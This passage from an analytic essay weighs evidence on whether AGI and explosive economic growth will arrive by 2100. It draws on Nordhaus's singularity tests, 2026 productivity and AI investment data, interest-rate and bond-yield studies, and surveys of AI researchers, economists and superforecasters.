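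The growth version gains much less. If AGI has an even chance of leading to explosive growth, the higher estimates for AGI imply a 36–40% chance of explosive growth by 2100. METR's findings may also justify lowering that even chance slightly. Anthropic is a software business with enormous amounts of capital, and its staff report working 12 times as fast, yet progress has only doubled. Either the reports are greatly exaggerated, or chips and other scarce inputs are already limiting progress. Factories, hospitals and building sites have many more tasks that AI can't yet do, so the same speed-up in office work would probably raise their output by less.

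## Whether economic statistics and asset prices show it coming

METR looked for acceleration inside the company where AI probably matters most. If the whole economy is heading for explosive growth, national statistics may already show faint signs of it, as may the prices of assets whose value depends on the next thirty years. The Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out which statistics to watch, and other economists have looked at interest rates.

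### Nordhaus's two routes

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015; journal version 2021) defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, a little below the usual threshold for explosive growth. He argued that rapid progress in computing need not speed up the economy, because people also want food and houses, and firms also need workers and energy. Whether it does depends on how readily consumers and firms switch to computing as it gets cheaper.

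The demand-side route runs through consumers. Suppose an economy makes information goods, whose productivity rises 10% a year, and handicrafts, whose productivity never rises. Overall growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by how much people spend on each, so growth speeds up only if spending shifts towards information. With σ now standing for the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods, the rule is

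yearly growth of (information spending ÷ other spending) = (σ − 1) × gap in productivity growth

If σ is 1.25, the ratio rises by 0.25 × 10, or 2.5% a year. Computers accounted for about 2% of spending in 2000, so at that rate they would have reached 2.6% ten years later, almost exactly their actual share. But a shift that small adds only 0.06 percentage points to growth. If σ is below 1, the Baumol effect dominates, and the economy eventually grows only as fast as handicrafts.

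On the supply side, firms produce with labour and with information capital such as computers and software. The amount of labour is fixed, while the capital keeps improving and firms can always make more of it. If firms can substitute capital for labour easily enough (σ above 1 again), capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and the economy comes to consist almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital. Nordhaus simulated this with a σ of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%, and exceeds the range of his chart after roughly 70 years. Wages also soar, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

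The pace of invention is constant in Nordhaus's simulation. Growth accelerates only because the fast-improving input replaces the slow-improving one, so the model leaves out AI that does research.

### Seven tests

Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side, and applied them to American data up to about 2014:

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
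|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift the other way since 1929 | Failed |
| Productivity growth rises | An average of 1.3% a year since 1949, drifting down | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | A fall of 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% after 2000 | Failed |
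| Capital grows much faster than output | Slightly slower than output since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Up from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012, including intellectual property | Passed |
| Wage growth rises | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% after 2000 | Failed |

Even the two tests that succeeded implied a distant date. If capital's share kept rising 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to get that far. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near", but called this conclusion tentative and suggested continuing the tests.

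Five failures out of seven are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tests overlap. Slow productivity growth nearly always means slow wage growth, and the tests of capital's price and quantity use much of the same data. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson points out that four of the six supply-side predictions had the wrong sign. That is a good reason to reject this model as a description of the years before 2014, but it is much weaker evidence about a singularity that begins with AI taking over research. Similarly, a participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* would, going by economic arguments of this kind alone, put the probability of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, while still leaving a meaningful chance that it comes soon.

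A common objection is that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology, much of which is free. Nordhaus estimated how much they miss. Businesses made 77% of American purchases of information technology in 2002, and when that technology makes an airline more efficient, the gain appears in the airline's measured output. He valued the time consumers spend online for pleasure at about 0.7% of GDP, and leaving that out would have lowered measured productivity growth by only 0.04 percentage points a year over two decades. Statistics could miss more of the benefits of AI, for example if free medical advice replaced many visits to a doctor. But a tenfold rise in growth would be far too large for errors of the size Nordhaus found to conceal.

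### The tests in 2026

American productivity growth has recovered to about its normal post-war rate after an unusually poor decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business, excluding farms, was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

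The quarterly figures are more striking but less reliable. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year, though robots and AI might be expected to raise it.

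Capital's share passes the test again. Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counted all other income as capital's, which would put capital's share at 47.3% now. At his rate of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096, so his projected date has hardly changed. To reach 80% by 2050, it would have to rise by 1.4 points a year.

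Hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year after inflation, much less than productivity, so wages again fail the test. In Nordhaus's model, wages grow faster and faster as the capital share rises. A rising share with nearly flat wages fits other explanations at least as well, such as higher profit margins or workers with less bargaining power.

The biggest change since Nordhaus wrote is in investment. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

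| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (billions) | $155 | $226 | $381 | $755 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Compared with US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% |

The percentages are approximate, since the companies also build abroad and some of the money goes to warehouses and offices. Even so, the 2026 figure is well above that of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. If spending stayed at this level, information capital would become a much larger share of all capital than it was in 2012. It would still be far below 80%, particularly because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years while buildings last for decades.

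Investment in AI also makes GDP growth hard to interpret. AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP over the year to the end of 2025. This growth came from building data centres and would have happened even if nobody found a use for them. Only productivity gains among AI's customers would show that the technology itself is speeding up the economy.

### Computing's share of the economy

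The demand-side test can use the share of the economy that goes to computing. In slides from May 2026, Jones charts information technology's share of American value added, which has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985 while the price of a calculation collapsed. People bought vastly more computing, but the lower price offset almost all of the increase. Jones attributes this to weak links.

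In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin puts the same question in terms of demand. If the price of computation halves and people buy twice as much, spending stays the same, and the elasticity of demand is 1. He notes that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that computing's share of spending has barely changed. Small differences from 1 have large effects. Suppose computing now takes 4% of spending and its price halves every two and a half years relative to everything else. By Nordhaus's rule, computing would reach 80% of spending in about 66 years if σ is 1.25, but in 16 years if σ is 2. If σ is 0.75, its share would shrink.

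Forty years of data suggest an elasticity near 1, but they come from machines that couldn't do most office work. An AI system that replaces an accountant competes for the accountant's salary, a much larger budget than the one for software. This is the best reason to think the elasticity could rise. Quiggin accepts the possibility, but in late November 2026 he thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected. Most of the money invested in data centres would then be lost.

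Given the investment figures, this test should produce a result within several years. If companies keep investing $755 billion a year, their customers must eventually pay them at least that much a year on top of running costs, or the investment will lose money. That is more than half of what information technology now contributes to American GDP, although some of the customers are abroad. So either computing's share of GDP should rise above its old range, or the spending should fall sharply.

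### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Statistics describe the past, whereas bond prices depend on what investors expect. The basic link between growth and interest rates is a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and good reason to borrow, so lenders will demand a higher rate.

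With an impatience of 1% and a θ of 1.5, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 4%, and expected growth of 10% gives 16%. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use a θ of 1 and find that growth of 30% would mean a real rate of 31%. They point out that fear of extinction should also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to use the money. Rates can therefore rise even if investors disagree about whether AI will bring rapid growth or extinction.

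The link between real interest rates and growth also appears in practice. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In survey data covering 89 countries, real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. But all this evidence comes from ordinary growth rates, and the periods in the first comparison overlap heavily, so it contains few independent observations.

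Real rates in rich countries were around 2% when they wrote, far below 31%. In a January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues had concluded from low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. The question was still open in 2026, when Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet visible in interest rates in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

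### How much probability a low rate rules out

It is tempting to conclude that investors give explosive growth almost no chance, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. A safe bond is worth most to its owner in futures where people are relatively poor, so the futures with ordinary growth dominate its price. Take a 30-year bond bought in 2026, an impatience of 1% and a θ of 1. Suppose growth will be 2% a year until 2046, and then either stay there or jump to 30%:

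| Chance of 30% growth from 2046 | Real yield on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

(The bond's price is the average of its value in the two futures, e^(−0.9) with ordinary growth and e^(−3.7) with the jump, weighted by their probabilities.)

A 10% chance adds 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy, while a 50% chance adds about 2 points, which would be hard to miss. Low long-term rates are therefore fair evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth more likely than not by the 2040s, but weak evidence that they dismiss it. They are no evidence about the second half of the century, because a 30-year bond bought today will have been repaid by then.

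### Bond yields when companies release new models

One can test whether yields move on news about AI, rather than how high they are. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The first version covered 15 major releases, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released an important model.

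Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth. To see whether the fall could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields moved around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. A movement as large as the real one had about a 4% probability in the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, allowing for the many types of bond they tested. The probability was 13% for a window twice as long, which is not strong evidence.

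They then split the releases by how the forecast date for general AI moved on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The date moved closer in 17 cases and further away in 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where the probability of a fall this large by chance alone was under 1% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. Yields didn't change significantly around releases in the second group.

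The pattern kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, but it could lose statistical significance when they dropped certain pairs or trios of releases. If thirty falls of a tenth of a point had all lasted, they would have taken 3 points off long-term yields, but yields did not fall by nearly that much between 2022 and 2025. Either the effect fades after the six weeks, or other news offset it.

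Under a simple version of the theory behind the Ramsey rule, each release would have lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over all thirty releases. Alternatively, each would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to believe that releases such as GPT-5 or Claude 4 had either effect. Andrews and Farboodi doubt it too, and they conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

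### Why bonds may stay quiet

Other economists have explained how good news about AI could lower interest rates. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca models an economy in which different people own different assets. AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In models of this kind, the gains go mainly to people who own shares. Others may expect their wages to lose value, so they save more and buy safe bonds.

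Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question the gloomy reading for a different reason. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this effect in the price of insurance against a US default and found no clear change around the releases. In Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fall when a company keeps its model closed and rise when it lets anyone download it. That would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains, but this is only one possible interpretation.

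Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from investment. They assume that the five companies are spending rationally and ask what growth would justify it. They estimate expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with enormous uncertainty, and a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth by 2030. Yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, because investors who face that much risk also want more safe assets. The weak point is the assumption that the companies are spending rationally, since telecommunications firms also invested heavily in the 1990s and many went bankrupt.

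Share prices could also move in either direction if a singularity were coming. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower the value of everything. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around the releases. High prices for AI companies could also mean investors expect them to take business from other firms in an economy that grows by 3%.

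Investors may also be wrong. Someone who believes that could bet on higher long-term rates, but the bet might lose money for years before it paid off, and the winnings would matter less by then because everyone would be rich. Few professional investors can wait that long, so the market is less able to correct an error about the 2040s than an error about next quarter's profits.

### How far the evidence moves the probability

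Failed tests for accelerating growth count most against an explosion that is close and gradual. Suppose a gradual acceleration that had already begun would have a 60% chance of showing clearly in the statistics by now, and ordinary fluctuations would have a 10% chance of looking the same. The probability of seeing no clear upturn is then 40% if such an acceleration is under way and 90% if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.44. For an explosion that starts suddenly in the 2040s, the ratio is 1, because the statistics of 2026 would look the same whether or not it was coming. If a fifth of the possible explosions this century are gradual, the overall ratio is 0.89.

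The bond market deserves similar weight. Suppose there is a 25% chance that investors would already have pushed up long-term yields if explosive growth were coming this century, and a 5% chance that yields would have risen that way if it weren't. The absence of such a rise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.79. Investors also read the productivity figures, so the two pieces of evidence overlap, and a combined ratio of 0.7 to 0.8 seems fair. This lowers the earlier estimate of 36–40% for the growth version by 2100 to about 28–35%. The estimate for the capability version hardly changes, since that version doesn't depend on GDP.

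### What would count as a signal

Heavy government borrowing or the data-centre boom itself could raise real interest rates, so a rise alone would not be enough to show that investors expected a singularity. A rise in real yields of 2 percentage points or more in many countries at once would be more informative, provided inflation expectations were stable and there was no sign that investors feared default. A jump concentrated in bonds that mature after a particular date would be better still, because it would show when investors expected the change.

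The clearest statistical sign of an approaching singularity would be computing's share of value added rising well above 4.5% while computing prices kept falling. Productivity growth above 4% for three or four years, in industries that use AI as well as those that build it, would be nearly as strong a sign. So would faster growth in both the capital share and wages, a combination that Nordhaus's model predicts but that does not appear in the 2026 figures.

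In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek lists the symptoms of an AI take-off in chronological order: rapid progress in sciences other than AI, a fall in the value of mental work, robots that build more robots, and finally rapid economic growth. If that order is right, discovery in fields such as chemistry and medicine should speed up, and wages for office work should fall relative to those for manual work, years before GDP growth accelerates.

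## What AI researchers, economists and forecasters expect

Surveys measure what people expect from AI more directly than bond yields and productivity figures do, and several large ones have covered events close to some version of the claim. Most of the groups surveyed think that very capable AI will probably exist by 2100, but none of them puts the chance of explosive growth close to 50%.

### Every task or every occupation

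Since 2016, AI Impacts, which also ran the study of technological jumps, has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

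An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second milestone therefore can't come later than the first. But researchers have always put it many decades later:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of every task by | 50% chance of every occupation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
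| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the later dates partly to the time the economy takes to adopt AI. This explanation doesn't fit the question AI Impacts asked, which was when people could build the machines, whether or not employers would use them.

*High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests two better explanations. First, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Second, people who gave a date for all occupations had already given dates for several specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver.

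Fear of disruption could explain the gap only if researchers thought disruption was quite likely. Suppose a researcher gives full automation an 80% chance by 2116 in an undisturbed world. To lower that to 50%, the researcher would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that rules it out. The list of jobs seems a likelier cause, because obstacles to replacing a surgeon are easier to think of than obstacles to replacing "tasks". The later dates may therefore reflect more careful thought, but they may also be too late, because people may find it easier to picture what a robot can't do today than what it could do in 2060.

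The two answers fall on opposite sides of 2100, but someone who weights them equally should still arrive at a probability above 50% for this century. The forecast for occupations reaches 50% in 2116, so it is probably only slightly lower in 2100, and the forecast for tasks passes 50% half a century before 2100. Neither milestone exactly matches the capability version of the claim. They are harder to reach because they include physical work, but easier because they compare AI with ordinary workers instead of top experts.

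Smaller choices in how surveys are worded and analysed also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and others for the chance by a given year. The second wording has tended to produce later dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how to turn thousands of answers into one forecast by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then combining the curves. Both steps require judgement. If three people give a milestone a 10%, 45% and 98% chance by some date, their median is 45% and their mean is 51%, so the choice of average determines whether the group's forecast exceeds 50%.

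AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the answers in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers are now two years old, so they don't reflect the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

### What researchers think of the intelligence-explosion argument

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked 299 researchers about a modern form of Good's argument. It supposes that AI systems do nearly all research and development, so that better AI speeds up technology, including AI itself. Within five years, the argument goes, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The researchers rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

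| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Of the respondents, 53% gave the argument at least roughly even odds, but only 29% thought it more likely right than wrong. Taking the midpoint of each range gives an average probability of about 44%.

Even that figure applies only if AI has taken over nearly all research. If there were a 75% chance of that happening this century, the probability of an explosion would be 33%. The argument is also only that feedback *could* speed up progress tenfold, and people can agree with that while doubting that it will.

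Researchers have considered an acceleration much more likely over longer periods. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median respondent also gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060, which implies at least a 40% chance of such a speedup by 2090. Many researchers who reject a sudden explosion may therefore still expect a slower one. But technological progress can speed up much more than GDP does, so the 80% figure is not a forecast of explosive economic growth.

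Superforecasters have been more sceptical about feedback within AI research. In METR's pilot study, they gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This rose only to 18% when they assumed AI that outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The odds therefore increased by a factor of about 2.5, which is surprisingly low for AI that could do most of a researcher's job.

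### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Nonresponse could, in principle, cause a very large error. If 53% of respondents give the intelligence-explosion argument at least even odds, they make up 8% of everyone contacted. The 85% who didn't respond could all agree or all disagree with them, so the true share is somewhere between 8% and 93%. If nonrespondents were half as likely to hold this view, the true share would be about 30%.

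The organisers tried to limit the problem by revealing little about the questions before people agreed to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the project, argues that critics underestimate the method because of misunderstandings. The answers also don't look like those of a worried minority. According to AI Impacts, 68% of participants thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

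The forecast dates for tasks also assume no major disruption to science, but many researchers now want to slow AI down. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If they got their way, the milestones could come much later than researchers forecast.

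### A panel's forecasts for 2040 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel every month because a one-off survey can't show whether people have changed their minds or whether different people have answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

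In April and May 2026, the institute asked how much AI would affect society by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these averages for the upper levels, which leave about 30% for everything below:

| Level by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
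|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Levels 9 and 10 together are a good match for the impact version of the claim. Experts give them a 35% chance by 2040, and superforecasters give them 31.5%. Both are below 50%, but 2040 is only 14 years away. A 35% chance over 14 years is about 3% a year, and at that rate the total would pass 50% before 2050. A constant rate is only a rough guide, but for these experts to consider the impact version unlikely this century, they would have to expect AI's impact to stall after 2040.

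Opinion has also moved in that direction among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Of the whole group, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

The panel's highest probability was for AGI. The institute defined it as commercial AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it does happen, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

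Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' forecast passes 50% in the late 2050s. This is the clearest case of a group giving something like the capability version a probability above 50%. However, the experts' definition of AGI is easier to meet than the capability version, because it requires AI to beat the best tenth of professionals rather than the very best, and does not require AI research to accelerate.

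The experts give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 but give AI a 35% chance of having an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. These answers seem somewhat inconsistent, but the experts may think AI could remake society while still failing at some office jobs. The gap is also partly statistical, because the 35% is an average, which a few very high estimates can raise, while the 20% comes from medians.

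The panel's 20% for 2039 is also far below the earlier estimate of 46–56% for AGI by 2036. The panel answered before METR's reports of November 2026, but it already knew about most of the growth in time horizons. If METR's findings about Anthropic have a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3, they raise the panel's 20% to 33% or 43%. Someone who trusts the panel should therefore still think AGI by the end of the 2030s is less likely than not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the panel's experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is one reason to go higher.

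*Introducing LEAP* initially reported that, in a forecast from the panel's first months, experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI that outcompetes any software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. The panelists had actually estimated what *percentage of the panel* would choose the rapid scenario, in 2030, as the best description of events. A panelist could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it and most would choose something slower, or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it. The institute corrected its wording after a reader pointed out the error.

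The same reader, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), complained that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. That is an exaggeration, since AI in that scenario is mostly an assistant. But the panelists could not choose a slower one, and a list whose lowest option is already impressive may lead people to expect more progress.

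### Why economists expect 3.5% growth from superhuman AI

The institute improved the question in a study of the American economy, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It asked each respondent directly for the probability of each scenario, and then for forecasts of the economy overall and under each scenario. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

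The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of the decade, whether or not people use it:

| Scenario for 2030 | Examples | Economists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | AI does nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47% |
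| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks; robots can help in any home or factory | 14% |

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, AI experts 62% and superforecasters 55%. An economist who dismisses AI as hype would be unusual in this sample, perhaps partly because the researchers looked for economists who study AI or technological change. They also recruited well-known economists in general, including Nobel laureates, and adjusted the results for differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

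The growth forecasts are much more conventional. The median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year in every group, which is 0.5 percentage points above typical medium-term forecasts and 0.8 above long-term ones. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. The last decade in which American growth averaged more than 3.5% was 1992 to 2001.

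These conditional forecasts are hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. If an AI worker cost $60,000 a year in 2030 and hardware costs kept halving every two and a half years, that worker would cost $15,000 a year by 2035, roughly the threshold for 30% growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. A forecaster who expects only 3.5% growth in 2050 has to think that weak links, regulation or slow adoption would cancel nearly all of the effect for another fifteen years.

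The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises why some economists doubt that AI will cause very rapid growth. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, the population is ageing, and trade wars or other conflicts could hold growth back. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. A few thought enough people would stop working to hurt GDP.

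Slow construction is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a much weaker one for 2050, because there would be twenty more years to build, with robots that can work in any factory. The lack of a precedent is a reason for a low prior, but economists who rely on it are not drawing on special knowledge of what happens once machines can do most jobs. The answers may also reflect how hard it is to take such a scenario seriously in a questionnaire.

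The economists did expect large changes other than growth. Under rapid progress, they forecast that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that members of the institute's monthly panel thought rapid progress could prevent more than a million deaths from diseases that medicine can't yet eradicate, and add ten years to life expectancy. Changes like these could partly satisfy the impact version of the claim, even with growth below 4%.

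### What a median leaves out

People can give a median growth forecast of 2.5% and still consider an explosion possible. Someone who sees a 40% chance of 30% growth and a 60% chance of 2.5% growth has a median of 2.5% but an average of 13.5%. The median of many people's medians leaves out even more, because it also doesn't depend on how high the most optimistic respondents' medians are.

The ranges people gave are more informative. Under rapid progress, the economists' 80% interval for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, which leaves about a 10% chance of growth above 7%. If rapid progress has a probability of 14%, the chance of both rapid progress and growth above 7% is about 1.4%. The total chance of growth above 7% is higher, because moderate progress by 2030 could still lead to much more capable AI by 2040. But 7% is less than a quarter of the usual threshold for explosive growth, so the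 typical economist in this survey gives the growth version a low probability for 2050.

The most optimistic fifth of respondents instead reasoned that scientific breakthroughs would outweigh an ageing population and political trouble. Some doubted that American GDP would still be worth measuring, because it was unclear whether activity in space would count or whether the United States would still exist.

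### Growth above 15% before 2100

The study by Karger and colleagues goes only to 2050. For the rest of the century, the best source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophes and other long-run risks. They first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later joined mixed teams and read other teams' arguments.

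The Asterisk essay that doubts the value of such debates reports the forecasts on one question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Superforecasters began at 5% and ended at 2.5%, while AI experts began and ended at 25%. The experts' odds were about six times the superforecasters' at the start and about thirteen times at the end.

Both numbers are upper bounds for the growth version, because 15% growth is only half the usual threshold and a single year of it would be enough. World output could also grow that fast while recovering from a terrible war. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 3 to raise a probability of 25% to even odds, and a ratio of 39 to raise 2.5% that far.

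The superforecasters' scepticism about growth didn't come from scepticism about AI. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. Under the tournament's rules, Nick Bostrom would decide whether AGI existed. Dividing their 2.5% chance of a year with 15% growth by 75% suggests that they saw only about a 3% chance of such a year even if AGI arrived. Davidson's figure for explosive growth after sufficiently advanced AI was 30%, about ten times as high.

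A 3% chance is too low, because it requires being 97% sure that weak links, regulation, physical limits or something else will always prevent a year of such growth, and nobody can measure how strong most of these obstacles are. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact. They have also shown their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two. That skill probably transfers partly to longer questions, since careful reasoning and attention to base rates help with both, but no one has been able to test it over eighty years.

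The AI experts' 25% has a different weakness. The institute invited people who work on existential risk, and someone who expects little from AI is unlikely to choose that career. Superforecasters have no such tie to the subject, but many knew little about AI when the tournament began.

### Where the disagreement lies

The institute tried again in 2023 with people chosen because they disagreed. It had 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, study each other's arguments for eight weeks. They discussed extinction rather than growth. The worried group lowered its median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.12%.

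That failure is weak evidence about AI experts and forecasters in general, because the institute had picked people from the two ends of the debate. The two sides' agreement about how capable AI would become is more useful. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

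Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger sample. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues measured how much of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different probabilities for the three scenarios and how much came from different expectations within each scenario. Different expectations within scenarios accounted for most of it.

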